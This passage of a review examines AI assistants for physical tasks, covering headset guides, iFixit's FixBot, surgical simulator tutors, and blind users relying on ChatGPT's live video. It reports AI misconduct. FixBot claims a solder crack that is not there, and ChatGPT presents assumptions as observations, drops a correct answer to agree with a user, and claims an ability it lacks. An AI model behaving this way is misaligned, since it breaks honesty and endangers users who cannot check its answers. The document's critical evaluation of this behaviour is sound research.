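A mechanic's version of the task model might require "cover removed" before "belt off". This check works when a finished step looks different from an unfinished one, but a tight bolt can look the same as a slightly loose one. The tourniquet task has a similar problem, because the strap has to go 2 to 3 inches above the wound. McGowan and colleagues suggest that displaying this distance may prompt the trainee to check it, which leaves the measuring to the trainee.

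They describe their findings as qualitative. In one cooking session, the vision model mistook a jar of peanut butter for a jar of jelly. They also caution that the models may not perform as expected in different lighting. The vision and reasoning models need considerable adaptation for each new use, which is a serious obstacle for a programme meant to help mechanics with a growing range of machines.

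### An independent evaluation with deliberate mistakes

DARPA had MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluate the prototypes independently. In the first round, the teams prepared for three kitchen tasks: making pinwheel sandwiches, brewing pour-over coffee and microwaving a mug cake. After a demonstration at MIT, the evaluators spent four weeks testing each system. They deliberately performed the wrong step, or performed the right step slightly incorrectly, to see whether the assistant detected the errors. In harder tests, they also made the lighting difficult. Laboratory staff from outside the project rated how usable and helpful each system was and how much they trusted it.

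The systems had mixed results on error recognition, the core of the evaluation. Marianne DeAngelus, one of the evaluators, said that no single system did best and that no error was caught by all of them. She suggested that combining some of the approaches might make up for their weaknesses. For example, if one system caught 60% of errors, another caught 50%, and their misses were unrelated, an assistant that passed on the alarms from both would catch 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). It would also pass on the false alarms from both. Lincoln Laboratory's public account gives neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether combining systems would be worthwhile.

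The next round covered applying a tourniquet, preparing a Black Hawk helicopter for flight and fixing a small engine. The engine task came closest to what DARPA had promised mechanics, but the laboratory's account ends before it reports the results. An earlier army trial of a system called AR Mentor involved maintenance as part of a training course.

The army is also pursuing a less automated approach. *Augmented reality transforms Army maintenance and training* (Savage, 2026) describes headset tools, demonstrated at Fort Bliss, Texas, that connect soldiers with human experts in real time. An expert on a video link can't see inside a cable either, but will probably know which measurement to ask for.

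### Whether headset guidance helps people finish a task

*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports numbers from a human study. DARPA funded the work, and DARPA (2023) lists the researchers' universities, Michigan and Purdue, among the programme's teams.

They recruited 12 people aged 19 to 29 from a US university. Each person made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did every task three times: with only its name and a brief description of the goal, with detailed paper instructions, and with an AI assistant in a HoloLens 2. The order varied between people. Two annotators then watched the recordings and marked whether each attempt succeeded, how long it took and which steps contained errors. The first attempts give the cleanest comparison, because nobody had yet practised the task:

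| Guidance on the first attempt | Successful attempts | Step error rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task name and goal only | 20% | 38.8% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 28.6% | 18.4% | 144 seconds |
| Headset assistant | 70% | 16.4% | 187 seconds |

The assistant more than doubled the success rate compared with paper, but the error rates per step were almost the same, possibly because it mainly prevented the errors that ruin a whole task. It also slowed people down, which could matter a great deal when someone is bleeding.

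These percentages come from at most 48 first attempts (twelve people and four tasks), or about 16 for each kind of guidance, so a single attempt can change a success rate by about six percentage points. Participants without instructions were also easy to outperform, because the annotators judged the order of steps against a standard recipe that those participants had not seen.

People who started with the headset later succeeded in 66.7% of unaided attempts, compared with 50% for those who started with paper. Bellos and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant is useful for training. That is plausible, but these groups were also small.

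The study can't show how much the camera contributed to the assistant's benefit, because the assistant differed from the paper instructions in several ways at once. It spoke the instructions, answered questions, watched for steps done out of order and checked in when a step took too long. A fourth condition, with the same headset but no access to the video, would have helped to isolate the camera's effect. Participants rated the clarity of the instructions highest (3.42 out of 5) and the relevance of the answers lowest (2.67), which would fit an assistant that helped mainly by explaining the steps well.

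The researchers also compared two ways of recognising the current step. A small classifier trained on footage of the tasks did better than a chain of general-purpose models that described the scene and matched the description to a list of steps. A mechanic who works on dozens of machines would need training footage for all of them to get the same benefit.

### Working out what the person has skipped

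A newer headset assistant avoids the need for footage by building its task model from written instructions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RegulAR*, have a language model divide the instructions into steps and actions and record which steps must come first. An action is allowed at a given moment if

- every step it depends on is complete, and
- the action itself is not yet complete.

Every 5 seconds, a multimodal model looks at recent images and names the action in progress. If that action is not allowed yet, the software reports that the person has skipped a step. The model only has to recognise what the person is doing, because the software infers what is missing.

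Twelve people made microwave scrambled eggs and scented candles, one with RegulAR and the other with a version that had the same model and instructions but no explicit record of the steps and their dependencies. The researchers deliberately introduced problems, such as supplying cocoa powder instead of pepper. RegulAR caught 76% of skipped actions, compared with 67% for the other version. The two differed much more in false alarms about skipped actions, with 5 from RegulAR and 45 from the other version. The version without the record repeatedly told one participant to add milk after it was already in the bowl, and the egg mixture became too thin. Half of the participants noted that RegulAR's recognition lagged, with some of its advice arriving too late.

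The same approach could stop someone from opening a machine before unplugging it. But the way RegulAR decides how conspicuous to make a warning would need changing for repair. It gives each affected action a score r, which is the action's importance multiplied by its risk, and combines the scores into an overall impact:

I = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

Importance is highest for early actions that many later actions depend on. This suits a recipe, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In a repair, though, refitting the cover comes near the end. If it is the ninth of ten actions in a fixed order, its importance is only about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so skipping it before switching the power back on would have an impact of at most 0.15, even at maximum risk. A repair assistant therefore needs to rate physical danger separately from disruption to the task.

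The instructions also have to be right. In tests of another headset system, *Guided Reality* (2025), the AI-generated guidance was correct for 65 of 100 steps across 15 tasks. The evaluators counted some usable guidance as wrong, but 17 of the failures came from an incorrect task plan. An assistant that enforces an incorrect plan will flag correct actions as mistakes.

### FixBot: a repair library with a voice

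In December 2025 the repair-guide publisher iFixit released FixBot, an assistant that draws on its large collection of human-written instructions. iFixit's *Introducing FixBot* describes how it is meant to work. The user first photographs the model number or picks the device from a database, because similar products can need different parts. On an iPad 2, for example, cracked glass can be replaced on its own, but on newer iPads the glass and display are a single unit. FixBot then asks questions to narrow down the fault, searches more than 125,000 guides as well as forum answers and manuals, and directs the user to a guide. If there isn't one for that model, it uses manufacturers' documents, web searches and information about similar products, which iFixit warns are not as good as a tested guide.

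FixBot is only partly a live assistant. It can hold a spoken conversation, but it sees only the photos the user sends. iFixit's *How to Use FixBot* still labels the voice mode experimental. With Gemini Live's camera sharing, the user doesn't have to stop to take photos. But like any assistant, Gemini Live needs to learn the device's exact model from a legible label or the user before it can tell whether a manual applies.

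iFixit describes FixBot as much better than other systems at not making things up, and it tests FixBot against thousands of real repair questions. The announcement has no scores from those tests. Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, said that FixBot had assisted with 15,000 successful repairs during its trial phase. Without the number of failures, that is not a success rate, and it leaves open how many of those people would have managed with the written guide. An article summarised in Briefly's *I repaired my car and home appliance with iFixIt's new AI app* also reports success.

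In *I couldn't fix it with iFixit's AI FixBot*, the technology journalist Sean Hollister describes a much worse experience using FixBot on three devices. The easiest job was opening a Nintendo 64 games console, for which iFixit has a guide. FixBot's instructions were mostly sound and encouraging but left out the guide's advice to remove two loose feet first, and they fell to the floor. When the lid wouldn't close, FixBot suggested several wrong causes. Google's Gemini identified the right one on its first attempt: a plastic guide on the power button has to line up with a switch inside.

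The second device was a Sony cathode-ray-tube monitor that came on only when Hollister nudged the power cord. Such monitors can hold a lethal charge. FixBot warned about the danger but told Hollister to discharge the anode, a high-voltage terminal, before opening the case, which is impossible because the anode is inside. It also recommended pushing a tool under the anode's rubber cap. Andy King, who founded a database of these monitors, said the cap on this type is glued in place and easy to break, and that it is better to leave the monitor unplugged for a long time.

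iFixit then uploaded the factory service manual, and in a second conversation FixBot did recommend waiting. But it went on to suggest removing the main circuit board to repair the power circuit, which is not on that board. It didn't ask about the cord until Hollister raised it. Shown a photo of the solder joints, FixBot reported signs of a crack, but King said that the joints were fine. This was either a misperception or a fabricated finding, and it happened to support the repair that FixBot was recommending.

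FixBot made the opposite mistake with a heat pump that was producing too little warmth. Its first suggestions included cleaning the filters, which seemed to solve the problem. Hollister didn't tell FixBot this and continued with the diagnosis, and FixBot eventually advised calling a technician without checking whether the filters were clean.

Wiens attributed this to the model adopting the viewpoint of whatever manual it was reading. The monitor's manual was probably written for technicians who would already have ruled out a broken cord, while the heat pump's probably directed owners to call a technician. iFixit's troubleshooting guides start with the power cable. A manual can show which board holds the power circuit, but the assistant has to ask the user which checks they have already done.

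Hollister's test is a year old and covers one person and three devices, so it can't establish how often FixBot fails. The headset studies above don't provide a failure rate either, since none measured whether a machine worked afterwards. A controlled study would randomly assign people to repair the same faults with FixBot, the written guide or a general chatbot, then count working devices, injuries and parts replaced unnecessarily.

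### A dead microwave oven

Wiens told Hollister that iFixit has a responsibility to do better on dangerous technologies "like CRTs and microwaves". A microwave oven is a good test because its greatest danger is invisible.

Suppose an oven shows no light and makes no sound, and its owner points a phone at it and asks what is wrong. The assistant can read the model number, see that the display is dark and look for damage to the cord. It can't see whether the socket has power, but the owner can find out by plugging in a lamp they know works. If the lamp stays dark, the fault is in the socket or the house wiring. If it lights up, the cause may be a blown fuse inside the oven, and checking that means opening the case.

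Many ovens contain a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, at around 2,800 volts. It can give a fatal shock after the owner has unplugged the oven. A resistor normally drains the charge, and the voltage falls according to

V(t) = V₀e^(−t/RC)

where V₀ is the starting voltage, t the time since the power went off, R the resistance and C the capacitance. With typical values of 10 million ohms and one millionth of a farad, RC is 10 seconds. The voltage is then about 1,030 after 10 seconds, 51 after 40 seconds and 7 after a minute.

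This formula holds only if the resistor works. If the resistor has failed, the capacitor can stay charged for much longer, and an assistant relying on the formula might wrongly tell the owner that an oven unplugged an hour ago is safe. The resistor often sits inside the capacitor's housing, so a safe oven and a dangerous one can look exactly alike, and a better camera or vision model would not help.

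Measuring the voltage is also risky. Many household meters are rated for no more than 600 or 1,000 volts, and using one here could injure the person holding it. A reading of zero does not prove that the voltage is zero, since a broken meter or a poor contact gives the same reading. Technicians therefore test the meter on a known voltage before and after the measurement.

| Question | What the camera can show | What would settle it | What the assistant should do |
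|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is it? | The label, if it is legible | A match between the full model number and the manual | Ask for a closer picture if any character is unclear |
| Does the socket have power? | Whether the plug is in | A working lamp in the same socket | Ask for this test first |
| Is the cord intact? | Cuts, burns and crushed sections | An electrical test of the unplugged cord | Tell the owner to stop using a damaged cord, and otherwise say that its condition is unknown |
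| Has the internal fuse blown? | Nothing while the case is closed | An electrical test inside the case | Refuse to guide the owner and suggest a repairer |
| Is the capacitor charged? | Nothing, even with the case open | A measurement with equipment rated for the voltage | Refuse to guide the owner, and require a trained technician to report a safe reading before continuing |

A task model like RegulAR's could block the technician's next step until the measurement is complete. But RegulAR detects completion from how an action looks, and a technician holding two probes against a capacitor looks much the same whatever the meter shows. The software should mark this step complete only when it has a safe reading and confirmation that the meter passed its own test. A picture of the meter's display could confirm the reading but not that both probes were making contact.

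The assistant can also refuse too early. If it sends every owner of a dead oven to a repairer, some will pay for a visit when the only fault was a tripped circuit breaker. It should first go through the safe checks outside the case, and explain the danger when it stops. The software should also have a fixed rule that blocks instructions for opening a microwave once the assistant has identified one. The model's own caution is not enough, because in its conversations about the monitor, FixBot gave the right warnings and then recommended taking the monitor apart.

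## Training: an army maintenance course and surgical simulators

A repair assistant succeeds if the machine works afterwards, but a training assistant succeeds only if the trainee can later do the work without it. Someone who follows spoken instructions perfectly may not have learned the procedure. To find out, researchers have to test the person again without the assistant, preferably some days later and on a slightly different task. Some assistants don't need to teach. If software helps a novice take a usable ultrasound image, for example, it may not matter whether the novice could do it alone.

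Bellos and colleagues' headset study found some signs of real learning, but it had only 12 participants. An army maintenance course and a series of trials on a brain-surgery simulator provide more evidence.

### AR Mentor: a talking headset for Bradley mechanics

In the mid-2010s the research institute SRI International built AR Mentor, which trained US Army mechanics on the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. *Augmented Reality Mentor Technical and Evaluation Report* (Kumar, Samarasekera and colleagues, 2017) describes a headset with a see-through display over one eye, a camera, motion sensors and a microphone. A small computer on the soldier's vest tracked the headset's position, and a nearby laptop handled the conversation.

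The developers had filmed the Bradley beforehand and stored visual landmarks for each part in different states, such as with the cargo hatch open and closed. During training, the software matched the live picture to these landmarks to work out where the soldier was and what they were looking at. It could then place arrows and labels over the real parts. Processing a video frame took 40 to 50 milliseconds, long enough for the soldier's head to move, which would have made the arrows appear to bounce around. The software prevented this by predicting the head's next position and drawing the arrows to match.

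AR Mentor predates large language models. Its conversations followed a task model that the developers built with Bradley experts. Soldiers on the course normally work in pairs, one doing the job while the other reads the manual aloud, and AR Mentor imitated the soldier reading. It could also answer common questions, point out a part or play a video of the step.

In the main comparison, 24 novices at Fort Benning, Georgia, learned the 33-step job of adjusting a switch on the Bradley's missile launcher. Six pairs used AR Mentor, and the other six had an instructor and the manual.

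| Average result | AR Mentor | Instructor and manual |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Time | 1 h 13 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Times an instructor gave guidance | 1.75 | 14.71 |
| Written test just after training (out of 14) | 9.77 | 9.88 |
| Written test a week later (out of 14) | 8.77 | 8.27 |

Kumar and colleagues found no appreciable difference in performance or learning. They call many of their conclusions tentative because the figures for errors and time cover only eight cases with AR Mentor and seven with an instructor. Samples this small could easily hide a real difference. Instructors gave much less guidance in the AR Mentor group, partly because the study's rules let them step in only for safety or when a soldier was clearly lost. They normally give a running commentary. Still, the soldiers did about as well without it, which suggests that one instructor might be able to supervise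 more pairs.

The written tests are the only evidence of what the soldiers remembered once the headset was off. Most of the questions were easy, with more than 70% of answers correct on 11 of the 14, which left little room for a difference between the groups. Both groups struggled with the reasons behind the procedure. Only a quarter of the soldiers could say when a vehicle's crew would need this adjustment, and only a fifth could a week later. A written test also can't measure whether a soldier could adjust the switch alone. To test that, the researchers would have had to bring the soldiers back to the vehicle and have them do it without a headset or an instructor.

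A small trial the year before included soldiers who had only the manual. They averaged 7 errors and took almost two and a half hours, compared with 2.75 errors and 73 minutes for those using AR Mentor. A third comparison, on finding electrical faults, favoured the instructor. Kumar and colleagues discounted it because the two soldiers with the instructor had received extra teaching beforehand.

AR Mentor copied the existing course step by step, so the researchers regard its results as a lower bound on what such a tutor could achieve. They may be right, but they didn't test a version designed to teach better.

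The army's current talking headset guide, the Enhanced Multi-Sensory Maintenance Assistant, also covers the Bradley. Savage reports that its stated goal is to reduce repair time, which a soldier could do every day without remembering any of the steps.

### What a surgical simulator can measure

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have tested AI tutors on larger groups and measured the students' skill directly. The students, most of them in the early years of medical school, remove a simulated brain tumour on a virtual-reality system called NeuroVR. They hold two handles that push back when the instruments meet tissue. One handle controls an aspirator, which removes tissue, and the other controls forceps, which lift the membrane over the tumour and seal bleeding vessels. The students aim to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible.

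The simulator records 54 variables 50 times a second, according to Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*. They include the size of the tumour and the position of each instrument. Software can calculate further measures from these readings. If the instrument tips are at (x₁, y₁, z₁) and (x₂, y₂, z₂), for example, the distance between them is

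d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²)

An instrument's speed is the distance it moves between two readings, divided by 0.02 seconds.

A simulator is a much easier setting for a tutor than a kitchen or an operating room, because the computer that creates the scene also has exact data on what is happening in it. The tutor doesn't have to judge from a picture whether the aspirator is touching tumour or healthy brain, so misperceptions and fabricated findings largely disappear. In a real operation, blood or a hand could cover the instrument, and the picture would not directly show how hard the surgeon was pressing.

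The main remaining risk is the choice of measure, because a tutor can measure every force and distance correctly and still coach the student towards the wrong goal. The simulated tissue may also not closely resemble a real brain.

The McGill tutors use the simulator's data instead of a camera and microphone stream and can't answer questions, so they are not live assistants in the full sense. But using the simulator's data lets researchers study coaching separately from perception.

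### Feedback between attempts

The first McGill tutor was the Virtual Operative Assistant. To create it, Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020), in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, recruited 28 skilled participants, half of them staff neurosurgeons. An algorithm searched 270 measures for those that best distinguished experts from novices, and the tutor coached students on four of them:

- the rate of bleeding,
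- the maximum force on the forceps,
- the acceleration of the forceps, and
- the distance between the instrument tips.

The tutor gave feedback after each attempt, not during it. Students had to reach expert level on bleeding and force before the tutor moved on to the other two measures.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 students to this tutor, to a human instructor who watched remotely, or to no feedback. A neural network scored each operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). By the last of five practice operations, the tutored students averaged 0.14, the instructor's students −0.62 and those without feedback −0.56. The tutored students also scored 0.53 higher than the instructor's students on a longer, more realistic operation.

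Surgical experts then rated recordings of the realistic operation without knowing who had taught whom. Their ratings on a seven-point scale were much closer, at 4.63 for the tutored students and 4.40 for the instructor's, and the difference was not significant. The same laboratory developed the tutor and the automatic score, and both rely on similar data about instrument handling. The human instructors didn't know what the AI was measuring. The automatic score therefore partly shows how well students learned the measures the tutor had coached them on, and the experts' ratings are better evidence of how much the students' surgery improved.

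### Side effects of coached measures

In the 2023 analysis, Fazlollahi and colleagues looked for changes that the tutor was not meant to cause. They used 180 measures to compare the first and last practice operations of the 23 tutored students and the 23 who received no feedback, with 14 neurosurgeons as the standard. In the tutored group, 62 measures changed significantly. Ten of these also changed in the group without feedback, so 52 changed only with tutoring.

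The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 180 tests would produce about nine significant results by chance if nothing had changed. Some of the 52 are probably flukes, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

The tutored students removed less healthy tissue than before and reached the surgeons' standard, while the students without feedback removed more. But the tutored students also became slower. At the end, their dominant hand moved 6.5 millimetres a second more slowly than that of the students without feedback, a large gap given that the surgeons averaged 13.5. They also removed the tumour more slowly, and the difference was about a third of the surgeons' average rate. Only the students without feedback had improved on this measure with practice.

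The slowdown is odd because the tutor coached students on the acceleration of their other hand. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one hand may change how the other moves. One-directional instructions such as "use less force" are another likely cause, because students who hear them after every attempt may keep reducing the force past the expert level. The tutored students did end up changing the force on the forceps less abruptly than the surgeons' standard.

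Beginners may benefit from working more gently, even if it slows them down. In the 2022 trial, the experts who rated the recordings gave the tutored students higher marks for economy of movement than the students without feedback, even though the tutored students were slower. But the tutor could not correct the slowdown because the speed of tumour removal was not one of its four measures. Fazlollahi and colleagues recommend that human experts weigh such gains and losses before a school adopts a tutor.

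### A tutor that speaks during the operation

McGill's second tutor, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), gives spoken instructions while the student operates. Every 0.2 seconds it checks five measures: the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the risk of bleeding, the distance between the instrument tips and the force on each instrument. Neural networks trained on operations by surgeons and students predict what an expert's value would be at that moment. Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, give the rule for when the tutor speaks. If x is the student's value, e the predicted expert value and σ the standard deviation, it speaks when

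|x − e| > σ for at least one second

One second covers about five checks, so a momentary slip doesn't set off a warning. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) lists the tutor's six fixed instructions in order of priority. Injury to healthy tissue comes first, then bleeding, and too much force on the aspirator comes last. So a student who presses too hard with the aspirator while a vessel bleeds hears only "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance," which doesn't tell a beginner how to stop the bleeding.

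Yilmaz and colleagues analysed results from 97 students in three groups. The first group received live instructions from ICEMS and, after each attempt, video clips of their own errors. The second had an instructor in the room who could also demonstrate the technique between attempts. The third received feedback only after each attempt. On the fifth practice operation, the ICEMS group scored 0.33 higher than the instructor's group and 0.27 higher than the third group.

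But the live instructions were still on during that operation, so the scores measure assisted performance. When the students did the realistic operation without help, the average scores were −0.23 for the ICEMS group, −0.26 for the instructor group and −0.34 for the group given feedback afterwards, and the differences were not significant. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the harder operation may have needed more students or more practice. They consider it less likely that the skills didn't carry over, but the trial can't rule that out.

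Experts rated the ICEMS group higher in the realistic operation than the group given feedback afterwards (4.30 against 3.47 out of 7), but not significantly higher than the instructor's group (4.11). These ratings deserve little weight because the two raters hardly agreed. Their kappa was 0.02, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

During the trial, students taught by human instructors began to press harder with the forceps, moving away from the expert level, and their risk of injuring tissue rose. The instructors could watch the instruments but had no readings of the force.

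Neither the tutor nor the experts' rating scale focused on how much tumour a student removed. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a trainee could handle the instruments correctly without removing enough tumour. A student who barely touched the tumour, for example, would cause little bleeding and apply little force.

### Giving the tutor's data to a human instructor

The next trial gave human instructors the information they had lacked. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 students in three groups. ICEMS detected errors in all three. In one group, the software spoke its fixed instructions. In another, an instructor saw a coloured signal for each error and read out the same words. In the third, an instructor saw the same signals but chose their own words to suit what the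 student was doing.

All the students did a first practice operation without feedback, four with it and a sixth without it, followed by the realistic operation, also without feedback. Davidovic and colleagues later analysed the instructions and instrument readings from the same trial:

| Average result | Software's voice | Instructor reading the software's words | Instructor using their own words |
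|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Instructions in the second practice | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Instructions in the fifth practice | 12.6 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Aspirator force in the sixth practice, without feedback (newtons) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Score on the realistic operation, without feedback | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

On the realistic operation, the students with personalised teaching did significantly better than both other groups, although their average was still on the novice side of zero. This is better evidence of learning than the 2024 trial's practice scores because nobody was coaching the students during the operation. But the groups' overall scores in the sixth practice didn't differ significantly, which Giglio and colleagues say may be due to fatigue.

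The number of instructions helps to explain the result. ICEMS gives an instruction only when it detects an error, so fewer instructions mean fewer errors. Students who listened to the software heard an instruction about every 25 seconds. They needed almost as many in the last coached operation as in the first, while with personalised teaching the number fell by nearly half. The software kept repeating sentences that weren't working. A better tutor might try something else after two or three repetitions, such as explaining which movement is causing the problem.

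The voice may matter as well as the words. In the fifth practice, students who heard a person read the software's instructions scored 0.23 higher than those who heard the software. Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) conclude in their commentary on the trial, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, that delivery is as important as accuracy. They write that the human voice also led to better results on the realistic operation, but that difference was only 0.03 and not significant.

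Pugh and colleagues also warn against making AI teaching too comfortable. Language models often flatter their users, and early evidence suggests that this makes students think less hard, whereas a suitable degree of difficulty makes learning last. The students with personalised teaching reported more frustration and found the material more demanding than those who heard the software. That fits the idea, although the trial wasn't designed to test it.

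The trial has two limitations as a test of combining people with AI. One surgical resident gave all the personalised teaching, so the benefit may be due to an unusually good teacher. The trial also can't show how much the AI's data added, because no group had a human instructor without it. A fourth group, taught by the same resident with the error signals switched off, would have helped to answer that.

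*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies with a total of 268 participants. Experts' ratings were 0.20 points higher with AI tutoring (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). Hanna and colleagues judged this evidence low in certainty, mainly because it depends on one study with a high risk of bias. The ICEMS score did not differ significantly, and students found the AI's teaching harder to follow. The review uses McGill's own score as a main outcome, so it probably relies largely on the McGill trials and adds little independent evidence. Hanna and colleagues favour combining AI with human teachers but say that this approach needs rigorous testing too.

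### Dependence and loss of skill

People can become dependent on guidance in two ways. Beginners may never learn a skill because the assistant always supplies the next step, and experienced people may lose a skill because they stop practising it.

For beginners, the simplest check is to compare their last attempt with help and their first without it. In Davidovic and colleagues' data, the students taught by the software pressed on the aspirator with an average of 0.14 newtons in both attempts, and kept their instrument tips about the same distance apart, at 9.9 and 9.8 millimetres. Their performance on these measures barely changed when the voice stopped, but they had little improvement to lose, as their aspirator force had been 0.16 newtons before any coaching. The students with personalised teaching got slightly worse, with the distance between the tips growing from 6.6 to 7.1 millimetres,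 but they kept most of their improvement.

This check took place minutes after the coaching ended. The McGill trials were all single sessions, so they can't show what students remembered a week later. They also can't show loss of skill, because the students had little or no surgical experience.

To measure loss of skill, researchers would have to test experienced people without the assistant, let them use it for months and then test them without it again. A comparison group would work without it throughout. Suppose mechanics find 80 of 100 faults unaided. With an assistant they find 90, but after six months of using it they find only 70 without it, while the comparison group has slipped to 78. The loss due to the assistant is then

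(80 − 70) − (80 − 78) = 8 faults in 100

An employer who looked only at assisted work would see an improvement from 80 to 90 faults found in 100. These mechanics find 90 with the assistant and 70 without it, so if it is unavailable for a fraction q of the work, they find 90(1 − q) + 70q on average. That is more than the comparison group's 78 as long as the assistant is unavailable for less than 60% of the work.

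The calculation that makes a modest loss of skill look acceptable covers only the times when the assistant is unavailable. Mechanics also need their own skill to notice when the assistant is wrong, so a test of skill loss should include some faults that it misdiagnoses.

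## Blind users and ChatGPT's live video

Unlike mechanics, who can look at the part themselves, blind people often have no quick way to find out that an assistant is wrong, because they usually turn to it for help with things they can't see. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) studied how six blind people and two people with low vision used Advanced Voice with Video, the live video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024.

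The researchers prepared nine everyday tasks. Four involved objects, such as finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. The other five took place in and around an unfamiliar building, where participants had to find an umbrella, a lift or staircase and a sheltered bench, and describe their surroundings to a friend or a driver. Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when safety required it. The researchers wanted to see how people used the assistant rather than how many tasks they finished, so the study identifies ways the assistant fails without measuring how often it does.

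ChatGPT did well when the answer was clearly visible. An 18-year-old with low vision held up three chocolate bars, and ChatGPT correctly read out their cocoa content as 70%, 55% and 65%. When glare hid a label, it told a blind man to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this had helped and read the label. With a photo-based app, he would have had to take a new picture for each attempt.

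### Silence while the camera moves

ChatGPT's video mode was turn-based, so it couldn't speak up without being prompted, but it agreed to requests that required it to. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round. Another man suspected that it would describe nothing new unless he asked. ChatGPT told him that it could describe what it saw as he moved. When it stayed silent while he panned the camera around the room, he said it was lying to him.

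All eight participants tried to get a running description, and none succeeded. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it. The replies were quick, and another woman praised the lack of delay compared with calls to human helpers. But quick replies don't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, such as a chair in their path.

### Errors of direction and distance

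All the participants complained about ChatGPT's directions. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, but the video showed none. It told another to turn round and go back when she had already turned. The app showed a warning against using it for live navigation when users entered video mode, but the text vanished quickly and screen readers couldn't read it.

Directions can mislead blind users when the camera points a different way from their body. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI, which answers questions about photos, for ten days. They wanted it to describe positions relative to their own bodies, not the picture frame. Suppose someone's phone points 30 degrees to the left of the way they are facing, and a bench 5 metres away appears in the middle of the picture. If the assistant says the bench is straight ahead and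 they walk 5 metres forward, they will end up about 2.6 metres from it.

Distance is hard to judge from a single image because an object's size in the picture is roughly proportional to its real size divided by its distance. A 2-metre door seen from 4 metres away looks as tall as a 1-metre cupboard seen from 2 metres, so the model has to use other clues, such as how tall doors usually are. Be My AI tended to avoid estimating distances and measurements, even when a participant asked it to guess how deep the snow was. Avoiding an estimate is frustrating for the user, but it is safer than confidently giving a wrong one.

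### Invented details and agreeable answers

When the camera didn't show the answer, ChatGPT often answered from general knowledge. A woman asked for the ingredients of two seasonings while the lists were out of view, and it told her what such seasonings usually contain. When she asked it to check the label, it repeated much the same list, then asked whether she could read the label herself. Asked about the calories in the juice cartons, it gave a typical figure of 150 to 170 per serving, although the cartons were labelled 35 or 100. It also told a woman facing a wooden door that the lift should be behind it, and didn't say that it had assumed this from typical building layouts until she asked.

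These answers come close to fabricated findings, because the participants had asked about what was in front of them. Words such as "usually" hinted at the problem, but the participants could not check the answers by reading the carton, as a sighted person could.

ChatGPT also showed sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A 24-year-old blind woman was holding two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly told her that both were ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer. She asked what the label said, and it told her that the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus", then apologised for having said ruby grapefruit.

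ChatGPT repeated the user's own guess to her as if the camera had confirmed it. Getting the scent wrong does no harm, but the same exchange about two medicine bottles could. Encouragement can also be dangerous. ChatGPT told participants they were doing great while misdirecting them, and one woman worried that it would tell someone to keep going straight just as they were about to step off an edge.

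Several participants found the conversation human-like, and one said that the voice gave him a "false sense of security". Another participant, though, said that she didn't really trust the assistant because she would always put safety above convenience. Chang and colleagues did not compare the voice with a plainer one, so these remarks only suggest that the voice raises trust.

### Checking an answer without sight

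Participants checked what they could by other means. They ran their hands along tables and walls indoors. They used their canes to find obstacles in hallways and asked ChatGPT about signs and lifts. A woman with some sight in one eye couldn't make out the glass doors ChatGPT described, so it told her to head for the bright area. She followed the light while listening for people coming in, and reached the entrance.

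Touch and hearing are good checks because they don't depend on the model. Asking again is a weaker check, since the same model may make the same mistake. A question that contains a guess can even lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, as happened with the spray bottles. By the time the woman asked a neutral question about the label, the wrong scent was already in the conversation. Starting a new conversation and asking the model only to read the label would have been a better test.

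Blind users often can't check colour, print or stains by touch or sound, so they have to rely on what they already know. When Be My AI gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, its user knew that the salad couldn't be that old. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, likewise found that people could verify descriptions most easily when they knew the subject. But a few of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants accepted wrong descriptions of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they couldn't easily check.

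Participants reported quick success in 286 of the 363 diary interactions, but in studies like this an error that nobody noticed could count as a success. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people who believed an object recogniser were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. In other studies, blind people often blamed their own photograph for an app's mistake. Users can check an answer with a second app, but that doesn't always settle whether the answer is right.

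### What has improved since

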